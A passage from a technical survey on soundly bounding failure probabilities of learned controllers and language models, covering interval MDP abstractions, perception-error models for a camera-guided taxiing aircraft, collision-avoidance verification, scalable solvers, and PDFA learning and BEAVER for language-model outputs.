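$N$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions, but a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. Suilen and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate along a path, so long horizons often need narrow margins.

For rare failures, Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful because its margin is the same for rare events as for common ones. It is better to use the zero-failure calculation from the earlier example of a thousand journeys. To rule out rates above one in a million at 95% confidence, we need

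$$(1-10^{-6})^N\le0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\ge\frac{\ln 20}{10^{-6}}\approx 3\text{ million}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 trillion trials for the same conclusion. If one of the trials fails, the exact requirement rises from 3 million to about 4.7 million. The Clopper–Pearson interval generalizes this calculation to any number of failures.

### A state that hides two modes

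Suppose an agent fails with probability 0.001 per step in its steady mode and 0.1 per step in its fragile mode. Each run stays in the mode it starts in, and 99% of runs start in the steady mode. The finite model doesn't record the mode, so both modes share one abstract state.

Over many runs, the share that fail at the first step is $0.99\times0.001+0.01\times0.1=0.00199$. A Markov chain with this failure rate at every step predicts that 9.5% of runs will fail within 50 steps. But if an input puts the agent in the fragile mode, the agent fails within 50 steps with probability $1-0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%.

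The prediction is also wrong on average, but there it is too high. Only 5.8% of all runs fail within 50 steps. Fragile runs tend to fail early, so nearly all the survivors are steady, but the chain applies the pooled rate at every step. If we fit the chain to all the recorded steps instead of just the first ones, the rate falls to 0.0012 and the prediction to 5.8%. That matches the average, but we still cannot infer the 99.5% from the chain.

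Collecting more data only makes us more certain of the pooled rate. With ten million runs, a 95% interval for the first-step rate is about 0.00196 to 0.00202, which contains neither mode's true rate. The interval is correct for a run drawn at random, but a model checker uses it as if it held for every state in the cell. Suilen and colleagues also stress that we need an extra assumption to conclude that more data will reduce the uncertainty in an interval model.

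A sound model needs the interval [0.001, 0.1]. Its upper bound over 50 steps is 99.5%, which holds for both modes but is very pessimistic for the steady one, where the true figure is 4.9%. Giving each mode its own cell would produce a tight bound for each, if we can tell which mode the agent is in. (The same problem can affect models fitted to traces of language-model agents, where the wording of a prompt may select the mode.)

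### Covering every state in a cell

To get a sound interval from data, we need to know something about how behaviour varies within a cell. Badings and colleagues choose the controller so that it removes this variation. They study linear systems whose next state is $Ax+Bu+q+w$, where $x$ is the current state, $u$ is the control input, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ and the offset $q$ are known. The random disturbance $w$, such as a gust of wind, is independent at each step and always follows the same unknown distribution.

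Each action in the finite model has a target point $d$. From any state in a cell, the controller computes the input that would bring the system exactly to $d$ if there were no disturbance. The action is available only if such an input exists for every state in the cell. With a disturbance $w$, the next state is $d+w$, wherever in the cell the system was. All states in the cell therefore have the same transition probabilities, so the grouping is a bisimulation and the only remaining error comes from sampling.

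The method estimates the probabilities by adding each of $N$ recorded disturbances to the target $d$ and counting how many results land in each cell. The same recordings work for every action, because only the target changes. The guarantee is statistical. With a chosen confidence, the controller reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states with at least the computed probability, from anywhere in the starting cell. This guarantee covers only the controller that the method constructs, not a network that has already been trained.

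In *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) assume that the unknown dynamics are Lipschitz continuous with a known constant $L$. This means that if two states receive the same input and the same disturbance, the distance between them after one step is at most $L$ times the distance before it.

Suppose $L=1$, a cell contains gaps from 10 to 12 metres, and a recorded step goes from 11 metres to 15.5. Every gap in the cell is within 1 metre of 11, so with the same disturbance each would have ended between 14.5 and 16.5 metres. This range overlaps the cell from 14 to 16 metres but isn't entirely inside it, so the step counts towards the upper bound on the probability of reaching that cell but not towards the lower bound. Clopper–Pearson intervals on the two counts account for sampling error.

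Large cells produce large ranges, which overlap many cells and rarely fit inside a single one. Nazeri and colleagues tested the method on a car with two state variables, using 200 million recorded steps and 144 cells. The bounds were vacuous when the cells were left whole, but informative when each cell was divided into four or nine parts, each with its own control input. With nine parts, building the model took 72 minutes and solving it took less than a second.

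The paper's model has 8,199 transitions. The paper allows each interval an error probability of 0.05/10,000 and concludes that the whole model is correct with probability at least 95%. This calculation seems to ignore the fact that, for each part of a cell, the algorithm uses the same data to choose the best-looking of up to 121 inputs. That choice favours inputs whose intervals are wrong in a way that makes them look better. A strict calculation would divide the error probability among the intervals for all the candidates, roughly 1,000 times as many. Since the data required grows with the logarithm of the number of intervals, this would take only about 50% more data.

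The Lipschitz constant is harder to check. No finite set of observations can prove that its value is correct, because the dynamics might change sharply between the observed points. Nazeri and colleagues mention ways to estimate it, but these need further assumptions, such as extra smoothness. If the constant is too small, the ranges are too narrow and the guarantee fails.

A trained controller adds another difficulty because it may switch actions abruptly. The car in the first example brakes below 16 metres, so with working brakes, a gap of 15.9 metres becomes 19.9, while a gap of 16.1 becomes 12.1. The next gap, as a function of the current one, jumps at 16 metres and so has no Lipschitz constant there. Nazeri and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the input the same throughout each part of a cell. For a trained network, we would first have to find where it switches, as Bacci and Parker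 do.

Hidden modes that persist from step to step would break both guarantees, because both methods assume that the next step depends only on the recorded state and a disturbance drawn independently at each step.

Estimating intervals can also require too much data, especially with many state variables. For such cases, *Constructing MDP Abstractions Using Data with Formal Guarantees* (2022) proposes fitting a distribution by maximum likelihood instead. If the disturbance is Gaussian, for instance, only its mean and standard deviation need to be estimated. But without a bound on the error in those two numbers, the resulting failure probability is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

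### Intervals that touch zero

If no recorded range fits inside the next cell, the lower bound on the probability of that transition is zero. The worst case may then exclude the transition, which can greatly change the long-run result. Suppose that at each step, a car in a narrow lane crashes with probability 0.001 and leaves the lane for good with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. In the worst case, it eventually crashes with probability 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. If the interval for leaving is [0, 0.5] instead, the car never leaves in the worst case and eventually crashes with probability 1. Over 50 steps, the same change raises the upper bound on the crash probability only from about 1% to 4.9%.

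*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls an interval model stable if every transition either is impossible or has a lower probability bound above zero. The same transitions are then possible whatever the exact probabilities are, so questions about what happens with probability 0 or 1 have the same answers as in an ordinary MDP.

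They use this to check requirements about endless behaviour, such as returning to a target again and again. A model checker turns each requirement into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress during a run. Some automata must guess about the future. Bahmani and colleagues prove that automata suited to ordinary MDPs also give correct results on stable interval models. Unstable models need a more restrictive kind of automaton, because the worst-case probabilities can depend on each guess. Their experiments covered models of a drone and a space shuttle, built with a tool based on the linear method above. All the models were stable, and the largest had 2,430 states and 14.9 million transitions.

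The linear method produces stable models partly because Badings and colleagues assume that the transition to a cell has probability zero if none of the $N$ disturbances lands there. For 10,000 samples and an error probability of 0.01, their own formula instead gives an upper bound of about 0.00145.

This assumption can undermine the guarantee. If a system enters an unsafe cell with probability 0.0001 per step, there is a 90% chance that none of 1,000 samples reaches it, and the model then gives a failure probability of zero at every horizon. So the stated confidence holds only if something else, such as a known limit on the disturbance, rules out the unobserved transitions.

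The car model by Nazeri and colleagues has only about ten next cells for each choice, so it also appears to leave out unobserved transitions. Adding them back with small upper bounds on their probabilities would restore the guarantee. But the model would be much larger and unstable, and its bounds over an unlimited number of steps could become useless.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

A controller that works from camera images is much harder to model, because even a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels has 216,000 values, and nobody can write down equations for every picture a camera might take. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and the network with a table of measured error rates.

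Their case study is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet, with 24 layers, estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from each image. A simple controller then steers straight, left or right. Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the distance into five ranges and the heading into three, and run the network on 11,108 images for which the true position is known. The results for heading were:

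| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the finite model draws a position reading and a heading reading at these rates, applies the controller's rule and moves the aircraft. For example, when the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the controller steers it right 27% of the time and left 12%, based on the published rates. The probability that the aircraft turns more than the permitted 35 degrees within two steps is about 1%.

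The size of this model depends on the number of positions and headings, so a much larger network would not change it. PRISM analysed 30 steps in under 0.1 seconds. The result is an estimate, though, because the model treats each measured rate as exact.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the failure probability, but only for up to four steps within two hours. These intervals left out readings that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 398 images taken from far left of the line was read as right of it. By the zero-failure calculation, the true rate of that mistake could still be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence. When they included the missing readings in one three-step test, the interval hardly changed.

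Both the estimate and the intervals assume that the images are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but in practice consecutive images show nearly the same scene. A shadow, for example, is a hidden mode. If it causes the network to make an error at one step, it will probably do so again at the next, whereas the model draws a new error each time.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found such a mode in the same system in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. TaxiNet reads the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They measured error rates separately for each kind of lighting and compared the results with those from pooled data. The table gives the highest probability of error within 40 steps if the aircraft has at least a 0.9 probability of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead.

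| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Pooled data | 0.307 |

The pooled model in effect redraws the lighting at every step, so its result is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

If nobody knows how the lighting will change, we can bound the probability of error for the worst order of bright and dark. Watson and colleagues find a condition on the starting position under which the probability of error after $k$ stretches of 20 steps is at most $1-0.694^k$ in any order, or 84% after five stretches. The bound still treats the error rates within each lighting condition as exact, and it doesn't cover conditions outside both datasets, such as fog if none of the images show it.

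*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* replaces each measured rate with a confidence interval, so the finite model becomes an IMDP. Each state records both the true position and the network's estimate of it. The paper's two-part guarantee is based on this model.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses such intervals at run time to block actions that might be unsafe given what the agent can see. With a stated confidence in the data, the agent stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $c^H$, where $c$ is the guaranteed probability of staying safe in one step. Over 50 steps, this lower bound is 61% if $c$ is 0.99 and 95% if $c$ is 0.999.

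An analysis can also do without error rates. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses the taxiing system assuming that the network's readings may be arbitrarily wrong. Such a worst-case result doesn't depend on the lighting or on any dataset. But arbitrary readings could steer the aircraft off the taxiway, so the proof has to assume that the readings meet some condition. Watson and colleagues point out that if the network violates the condition, this approach can't be used to estimate how likely a failure is.

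## How large a learned controller can these methods handle?

The analysis of the 24-layer TaxiNet took a fraction of a second, while Bacci and Parker needed over two hours for some bounds on a two-layer controller. The TaxiNet result is an estimate, which takes much less computation than a worst-case bound. But even for worst-case bounds, network size is only one of several things that determine whether an analysis finishes.

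### What makes an analysis large

The number of state variables usually matters most, because the number of cells grows exponentially with it. With 100 cells per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells, and a system with six has $100^6$, or a trillion. At one millisecond per cell, a single processor would need about 32 years to check them all.

The transitions take up even more space. A model with $n$ cells has up to $n^2$ transitions for each action, and an interval model stores two bounds for each transition. At eight bytes per bound, that is 1.6 gigabytes per action for 10,000 cells and $1.6\times10^{25}$ bytes per action for a trillion. Many tools store only the transitions that can occur, but with Gaussian noise every cell can lead to every other.

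For a worst-case bound, finding every action the network might choose in a cell takes longer for larger networks, as Vinzent and colleagues' proof times showed. *Trainify* avoids this extra time by training the network on whole cells.

The number of possible actions matters most when searching for a controller rather than checking one. A robot with two control inputs and 21 settings for each has 441 possible actions, and a robot with five such inputs has about 4 million. A trained controller usually picks only one or a few of these actions within a given cell, so checking it usually involves far fewer.

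The last two factors, the horizon and the required tightness, are linked. On a fixed grid, each extra step adds one round to the recursion, so the computation grows in proportion to the horizon. But slack can build up from step to step, so a longer horizon may need smaller cells to give an equally tight bound.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The 2021 analysis by Katz and colleagues shows how these factors combine. Their controller imitates a large lookup table that gives pilots one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". It consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has five hidden layers of 25 neurons. Each network's four inputs are the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. This time counts down from 40 seconds in one-second steps, so every encounter ends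 within 40 steps.

The algorithm finds which advisories are possible in each part of the input space by splitting cells, much as Bacci and Parker's MOSAIC does. It starts from one cell that covers the whole space and checks each cell with a verification tool called ReluVal. To save time, it first runs the network at each cell's corners. If two corners get different advisories, the cell needs splitting, and the algorithm uses the corners to choose which variables to split. For the full model, this took 11 minutes, compared with 42 minutes when the algorithm split every variable each time and an estimated 4.4 hours for a uniform grid.

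Katz and colleagues first tried the method on a smaller version of the problem, in which the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second. Splitting by advisory produced 340,000 cells, but the bound on the probability of a near mid-air collision was still 1. The aircraft's movement kept the bound loose, because each random acceleration can lead from one cell to several next cells, and the analysis has to assume the worst of them. Katz and colleagues therefore added a second rule, which splits a cell if the collision bounds of its next cells differ by more than a threshold.

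| Threshold for splitting | Cells | Time on five cores | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second rule | 340,000 | 2.6 minutes | 1 |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 3.6 minutes | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 9.4 minutes | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 minutes | 0.0305 |
| 0.005, plus a rule for advisories | 12 million | 106 minutes | 0.0268 |

At first, doubling the number of cells did not lower the collision bound. The last row adds a rule that splits cells where the possible advisories have very different collision bounds. This took four times as long and lowered the bound by only 0.0037. The final model still had only about a twentieth as many cells as a uniform grid of the smallest cells, which would have 236 million.

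The full model lets the other aircraft's vertical speed vary. Adding this one variable increased the running time from under two hours on five cores to about ten days on nine slower ones. The resulting bound of 0.0605 comes from a cell where the aircraft is descending at almost 100 feet per second, the model's maximum, towards another aircraft about 660 feet below that is descending more slowly. If both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473.

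That worst cell spans 7.8 feet of altitude and 0.78 feet per second of each vertical speed. Dividing the whole range into cells of this size would give 134 million cells for each combination of countdown second and previous advisory, or about 50 billion in total. Katz and colleagues expect more computing power to tighten the bound, but they say the method won't scale well to controllers that take images as input.

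### Neural models of the environment

In the collision-avoidance study, the controller is a network and the environment follows simple equations. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) instead uses networks to model the environment. For each available action, one network predicts the next state, and the model adds Gaussian noise to the prediction. The method then finds a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the probability of success.

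Building an interval model starts with computing two linear functions for each cell, one that stays below the network's output and one that stays above it. These give a box that contains every prediction the network can make from that cell. If the noise is independent in each variable (after a change of coordinates if necessary), the probability of landing in another cell is highest when the prediction is as close as possible to the other cell's centre and lowest when it is as far away as possible, so checking a few points in the box is enough to find both probabilities.

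For example, suppose the state has one variable, the network predicts a next state between 1 and 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The prediction closest to the cell from 3 to 4 is 2, which gives a probability of 0.136 of landing in that cell. The farthest is 1, which gives 0.021. The interval for this transition is therefore [0.021, 0.136].

The method starts with large cells and splits those that contribute most to the uncertainty. A cell gets a high score if its bounds are far apart and the transitions leading into it have wide intervals. In a test where a car with three state variables had to overtake an obstacle, the method produced about 10,000 cells after 36 minutes, roughly a fifth as many as a uniform grid of the smallest cells would have.

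The largest test had five state variables, three actions and networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons. The abstract mentions "hundreds of neurons per layer", but 100 is the largest number in the experiments. The test took about two hours on a laptop, and the final model had around 15,000 cells. A uniform grid with that many cells would have fewer than seven intervals per variable. The bounds showed that, starting from any state in a large part of the state space, the controller would either almost always or almost never succeed.

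These bounds are worst-case guarantees about the neural model and its assumed noise. They hold for the real system only if the network's predictions are accurate and the real disturbances follow the assumed distribution.

### Using a network to narrow the search

In *NNSynth*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) use a network only to speed up the search for a controller. They train the network to imitate an expert and run it at the centre of each cell. They then compute transitions only for the action it suggests and for similar actions. The final controller is a table with one action per cell and time step, so it doesn't include the network. If the table isn't good enough, they train a new network to imitate the table, train it further, and repeat the search.

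For a robot with two state variables, this reduced the number of actions considered per cell from 441 to 100. The table compares the running times with those of AMYTISS, an existing tool that considers every action. Both ran on a single processor core.

| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | Cell–action pairs | AMYTISS | NNSynth | Average success probability with NNSynth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
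| Robot | 2 | 16 | 705,600 | 108 s | 49 s | 96% |
| Room temperature | 5 | 8 | 3.4 million | 9.6 hours | 5.3 minutes | 95% |
| Traffic | 5 | 7 | 125 million | 6.4 hours | 6.1 minutes | 80% |

The speed-ups on the two larger problems were 108-fold and 62-fold. The success probabilities are less secure, because NNSynth computes every transition from the centre of a cell, which isn't sound on its own. Sun and Shoukry correct for this with a theorem that limits the difference between the finite model and the real system to

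$$\lambda H A L,$$

where $\lambda$ is the width of a cell, $H$ is the horizon, $A$ is the volume of the state space, and $L$ limits how fast the probability density of the next state can change as the current state changes. The guaranteed success probability is the computed one minus this margin.

For the robot, $\lambda=0.5$, $H=16$ and $A=400$. The noise is Gaussian with a variance of 0.75 in each direction, so $L$ is about 0.15 and the margin is about 475. A probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so this margin guarantees nothing and the 96% is only an estimate. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 140 billion cells instead of 1,600. The room-temperature benchmark has much narrower noise, so its density changes faster and its margin is probably even larger.

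Narrowing the search doesn't depend on this theorem. Leaving out actions reduces the choice of controllers but doesn't hide anything the chosen controller might do. If we replaced the centre-point calculation with intervals that cover the whole cell, the result would be sound, and the network could still avoid most of the search.

### Storing each variable separately

If the noise affects each state variable independently, the finite model can store much less. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, keep separate probability intervals for each variable instead of one interval for every pair of cells. If $d$ variables are each divided into the same number of parts, giving $n$ cells in total, an ordinary interval model stores up to $2n^2$ numbers per action, and theirs stores $2dn\sqrt[d]{n}$. For six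 variables with eight parts each, that is 25 million numbers instead of 137 billion.

Keeping the variables separate also tightens the bounds. Suppose the wind pushes a robot north with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise south. Independently, it pushes the robot east with a probability in the same range, and otherwise west. There are pits to the north-east and south-west.

An ordinary interval model multiplies the bounds, which gives each of the four corners a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. In the worst case, each safe corner has a probability of 0.16, which leaves 0.68 for the pits. But independent winds can't produce this combination, and the true maximum for the pits is $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$.

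Computing that maximum exactly is hard with many variables, so Mathiesen and colleagues handle one variable at a time. In this example, their method lets the chance of going east depend on whether the robot went north or south, which gives a bound of 0.6. This bound is still sound and is tighter than 0.68. They prove that their bounds are never looser than those of an ordinary model with multiplied intervals.

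The largest tests had six and seven state variables, with eight cells per variable. Both assessed how likely the system was to stay safe for ten steps.

| State variables | Cells | Memory | Memory for an ordinary interval model | Total time | Average lower bound on staying safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 262,144 | 0.24 GB | 1,100 GB | 6 minutes | 0.958 |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | 2.3 GB | 70,400 GB | 3.9 hours | 0.952 |

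Memory was no longer the obstacle, but the number of calculations in each round still grows roughly with the square of the number of cells. Adding a seventh variable multiplied the running time by 38. At that rate, adding an eighth would increase it to about six days.

Both systems were linear, with no control inputs and no learned parts. For a cart-pole system with a neural model of the environment and 192,000 cells, building the abstraction took 4 minutes, compared with almost 12 hours using the 2022 method by Adams and colleagues. But the average lower bound on the probability of staying safe was only 0.004, so the faster method guaranteed almost nothing for most starting states. For a car with three state variables, whose motion had been learned from data with a Gaussian process (a statistical model that also gives the uncertainty of its predictions), the average lower bound on the probability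 of success rose from 0.216 to 0.362.

Requiring noise to be independent is a restriction. If a gust both pushes a drone sideways and tilts it, the two changes are linked, and separate intervals for position and angle may leave out combinations that occur. Mathiesen and colleagues can handle some kinds of dependence, but not all, by mixing several distributions that each have independent noise.

### Getting more from the same cells

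We can also tighten a bound by changing the finite model but keeping the same cells. Gracia and Lahijanian use a set-valued MDP, which divides the possible disturbances into regions instead of bounding each transition separately. This excludes many of the impossible distributions that ordinary intervals allow.

Suppose a gust is equally likely to fall into any of five ranges. For each range, we compute the set of states the system could reach from the current cell and list every cell that set touches. The model moves to each group of cells with a probability of exactly 0.2, and in the worst case it lands in the most dangerous cell in that group. This is the rule Katz and colleagues used for their small number of possible accelerations, extended to continuous disturbances.

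Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same division of states and disturbances, these models are at least as tight as interval models, even if the interval model also has bounds for arbitrary groups of cells. The table gives the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on success and the time taken to compute the bounds and, where needed, a controller.

| Benchmark | Cells | Gap with intervals | Gap with sets | Time with intervals | Time with sets |
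|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 2 variables | 5,626 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 16.9 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Vehicle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 6.8 minutes | 24.4 minutes |
| Temperature, 4 variables | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1.1 minutes | 6.8 minutes |

For the vehicle with three variables, the average lower bound on success rose from 0.479 to 0.707 over a sample of starting cells. The success rate estimated in simulation was about 0.9, roughly 0.2 above the higher bound. Part of this gap depends on how finely the disturbances are divided. With the same cells but 37 disturbance regions instead of 101, the set-valued model's lower bound was 0.411.

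More variables tend to make the groups larger and increase their overlap, which is why the new model was slower on the last two benchmarks. None of the benchmarks included a neural network. The method needs only a way to compute where the system can go from a cell under each range of disturbances, so it should also work for a trained controller if we can bound the controller's actions in each cell.

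### Faster solvers

Once the model exists, a parallel solver can shorten the remaining work. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) presents a solver that runs on ordinary processors or graphics processors. It processes all cells in parallel, and also parallelises the sorting algorithm that finds the worst case within each cell. To find how much of the spare budget each next state gets, the solver computes running totals of the interval widths in sorted order. A graphics processor can compute these totals in a few parallel rounds instead of processing the states one at a time.

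They compared it with two existing tools on 35 interval models with up to tens of millions of transitions. For 200 steps of the largest model, the times were:

| Solver | Time |
|---|---|
| bmdp-tool | 6,865 s |
| PRISM | 1,235 s |
| IntervalMDP.jl, ordinary processor | 372 s |
| IntervalMDP.jl, graphics processor | 30 s |

These times exclude building the model and loading it from a file. In the five-variable test by Adams and colleagues, building the abstractions took 1.5 of the two hours, so even an instant solver would have saved only half an hour. For the seven-variable linear system, solving the model took more than 99% of the time. A graphics processor also usually has less memory than the main processor, which limits the size of the model it can hold.

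### The largest results

Tools for neural controllers also compete each year at ARCH, a competition for verifying systems with continuous motion. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the competition's category for neural-network control, where the environment usually follows differential equations. Tools for this kind of problem, such as Verisig and Polar, can prove that a failure is impossible, but they can't show how unlikely a rare failure is, which is why Katz and colleagues used a probabilistic model.

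The table lists some of the largest results of each kind. "Learned part" gives the number of hidden layers and neurons per layer where these are known.

| Kind of result | System and study | State variables | Learned part | Abstract states | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Collision avoidance (Katz and colleagues) | 4, plus the previous advisory | Controller: nine networks, 5 × 25 | Not stated for the full model | 10 days | Probability of near collision below 0.0605 within 40 steps |
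| Worst-case | Cart-pole (Bacci and Parker) | 4 | Controller, 3 × 64 | Up to 75,000 | 30 minutes | Failure bound near 0 for most starts, up to 0.33 for a few, over 7 steps |
| Worst-case | Quadrotor (Tian and colleagues) | 12 | Controller, reduced to three linear formulas | 1 | 18 minutes | Reachable states computed for 15 steps |
| Worst-case, for the learned model | Five-variable system (Adams and colleagues) | 5 | Environment model, 5 × 100 | 15,000 | 2 hours | Near-certain success or failure from much of the state space |
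| Worst-case | Linear system (Mathiesen and colleagues) | 7 | None | 2.1 million | 3.9 hours | Average lower bound of 0.952 on staying safe for 10 steps |
| Statistical | Car with unknown dynamics (Nazeri and colleagues) | 2 | Transition intervals, from 200 million recorded steps | 144 cells, each in nine parts | 72 minutes | Informative bounds, with a stated confidence of 95% |
| Statistical in form, but vacuous | Lunar lander (Delgrange and colleagues) | 8 | Controller and abstraction | 16,384 | Not comparable | Error bound of 13 on a probability |
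| Estimate | Taxiing by camera (Păsăreanu and colleagues) | 2 | Perception network with 24 layers | 15 combinations of position and heading | Under 0.1 seconds | Failure probabilities for 30 steps |
| Estimate | Traffic control (Sun and Shoukry) | 5 | Network that guides the search | 125 million cell–action pairs | 6 minutes | Average success probability of 80% over 7 steps |

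## Can a language model's own output be bounded soundly?

A language model is a learned controller that chooses at random. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program draws a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The probabilities depend only on the text so far, so the process is a Markov chain.

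*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of this chain. Let $T$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $K$ the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can read at once. The states are all texts of up to $K$ tokens, about $T^K$ in total. Each state leads to $T$ next states, one for each token that can be added. Once the window is full, adding a token also removes the oldest one.

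A language model with two tokens and a window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Zekri and colleagues trained a network of this size on a string of zeros and ones and wrote out its complete transition matrix. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, they count about $10^{9632}$ non-zero transitions. By comparison, the Bluetooth models mentioned earlier had on the order of $10^{10}$ states. The chain for GPT-3 is finite and leaves nothing out, but no computer could store it.

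The simplest way to shrink the chain is to keep only the last token. Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Memory as a Markov Matrix* to study how models can learn new words. A chain for GPT-4 would have about 100,000 states. But "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" would share a state because both end in "is", and no single probability of "Paris" is right for both. Pethkar and colleagues acknowledge that real language models depend on more than the last token, so the small chain gives only estimates.

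### Merging texts that have the same future

A better approach is to merge two texts only if the model's predictions stay alike whatever text is added to both. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) develops the theory for this approach. Its method learns an automaton with finitely many states, each of which assigns a probability and a successor state to every possible next token.

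Write $M(u)$ for the model's next-token distribution after the text $u$. Two texts $u$ and $v$ belong to the same state if

$$M(uw)\sim M(vw)\quad\text{for every continuation } w,$$

where $\sim$ means that two distributions count as equivalent. One option is to cut the range from 0 to 1 into $\kappa$ equal intervals and to treat two distributions as equivalent if they put each token's probability in the same interval. Merged texts then stay merged whatever token comes next, as in a bisimulation. A relation with this property is a congruence.

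Merging texts whose probabilities differ by at most 0.1 would make the groups depend on the order of the comparisons. For example, if a token has probability 0.50 after one text, 0.58 after a second and 0.66 after a third, the second text matches both of the others, but the first and third don't match each other. Fixed intervals avoid this problem, although they may separate close probabilities such as 0.499 and 0.501.

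If the merging were correct, the automaton would give a sound interval Markov chain, because every text in a state would have next-token probabilities within that state's intervals. With $\kappa=100$ and ten possible tokens, the intervals would be fairly tight. With 50,000 tokens, nearly all would have the interval from 0 to 0.01, and in the worst case all of the probability could fall on the 100 most dangerous tokens.

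The learning algorithm uses two kinds of query. A membership query runs the model on one text and returns its next-token distribution. An equivalence query checks whether the automaton agrees with the model on every possible text and, if not, returns a text on which they differ.

The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each text and a column for each continuation it has tried. Texts with equivalent rows form a state. If a token leads to a row that isn't equivalent to those of any existing state, the algorithm adds a state. If two texts in one state behave differently after the same token, it adds a column that separates them. Once neither happens, it builds the automaton and makes an equivalence query. If the query returns a counterexample, the algorithm adds more rows and repeats the process, much as in abstraction refinement.

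This process ends with a correct automaton if the texts fall into finitely many groups. A fixed context window ensures that they do, but the automaton could still be as large as the full chain.

The equivalence query is the weak point, because nobody can compare an automaton with a large model on every text. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) instead compare the automaton with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on random texts that the automaton generates (*Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning*). A thousand matches in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the two differ on fewer than 3 in 1,000 such texts.

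Random testing isn't enough for soundness. Suppose a model behaves dangerously after one particular ten-digit code. Ten random digits match the code with probability one in ten billion, so the test would almost certainly miss it. The automaton might then merge texts that contain the code with harmless ones, and the failure probability calculated from it would be too low.

Carrasco and colleagues made learning feasible by restricting what GPT-2 could write. In one experiment, it had to complete "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in" with one of ten fields, and they kept the two most probable. With one tokenizer setting, the automaton gave medicine 0.57 and engineering 0.43 for the man, and medicine 0.65 and business 0.35 for the woman. With another setting, art came first for both, at 0.72 and 0.80. The apparent bias depended heavily on how the tokenizer split the words.

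In a second experiment, GPT-2 wrote numbers between 0 and 1, one digit at a time. After 30 seconds of learning, standard tests detected no difference between 10,000 numbers drawn from the automaton and 10,000 drawn from GPT-2. The experiment was then repeated with all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which contain several digits, and 300 seconds of learning. The automaton's numbers still matched GPT-2's in a histogram with 10 bars but clearly differed in one with 20.

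### Bounding the response to one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to a single prompt breaks a rule, without merging any texts. A program called an oracle checks whether a complete response breaks the rule, for example by searching it for a leaked email address.

The BEAVER tool builds a tree of possible responses, called a token trie. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds a token. The probability of reaching a node is the product of the token probabilities along its path. A single forward pass, meaning one run of the model on a partial response, gives the probability of every possible next token.

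The leaves of the tree form the frontier. Some are complete responses that the oracle has passed, and some are complete responses that it has failed. The rest are unresolved, either because they are unfinished or because the oracle hasn't checked them yet. If the failed leaves have total probability $V$ and the unresolved ones $U$, then

$$V\;\le\;\Pr(\text{violation})\;\le\;V+U.$$

BEAVER starts with only the root, so the bounds are 0 and 1. It then repeats these steps:

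1. Pick the most probable unresolved leaf.
2. If it is a complete response, run the oracle on it.
3. If it is unfinished, run the model once and replace the leaf with its children.
4. Stop when every unresolved leaf has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, a chosen tolerance, or when the budget of forward passes runs out.

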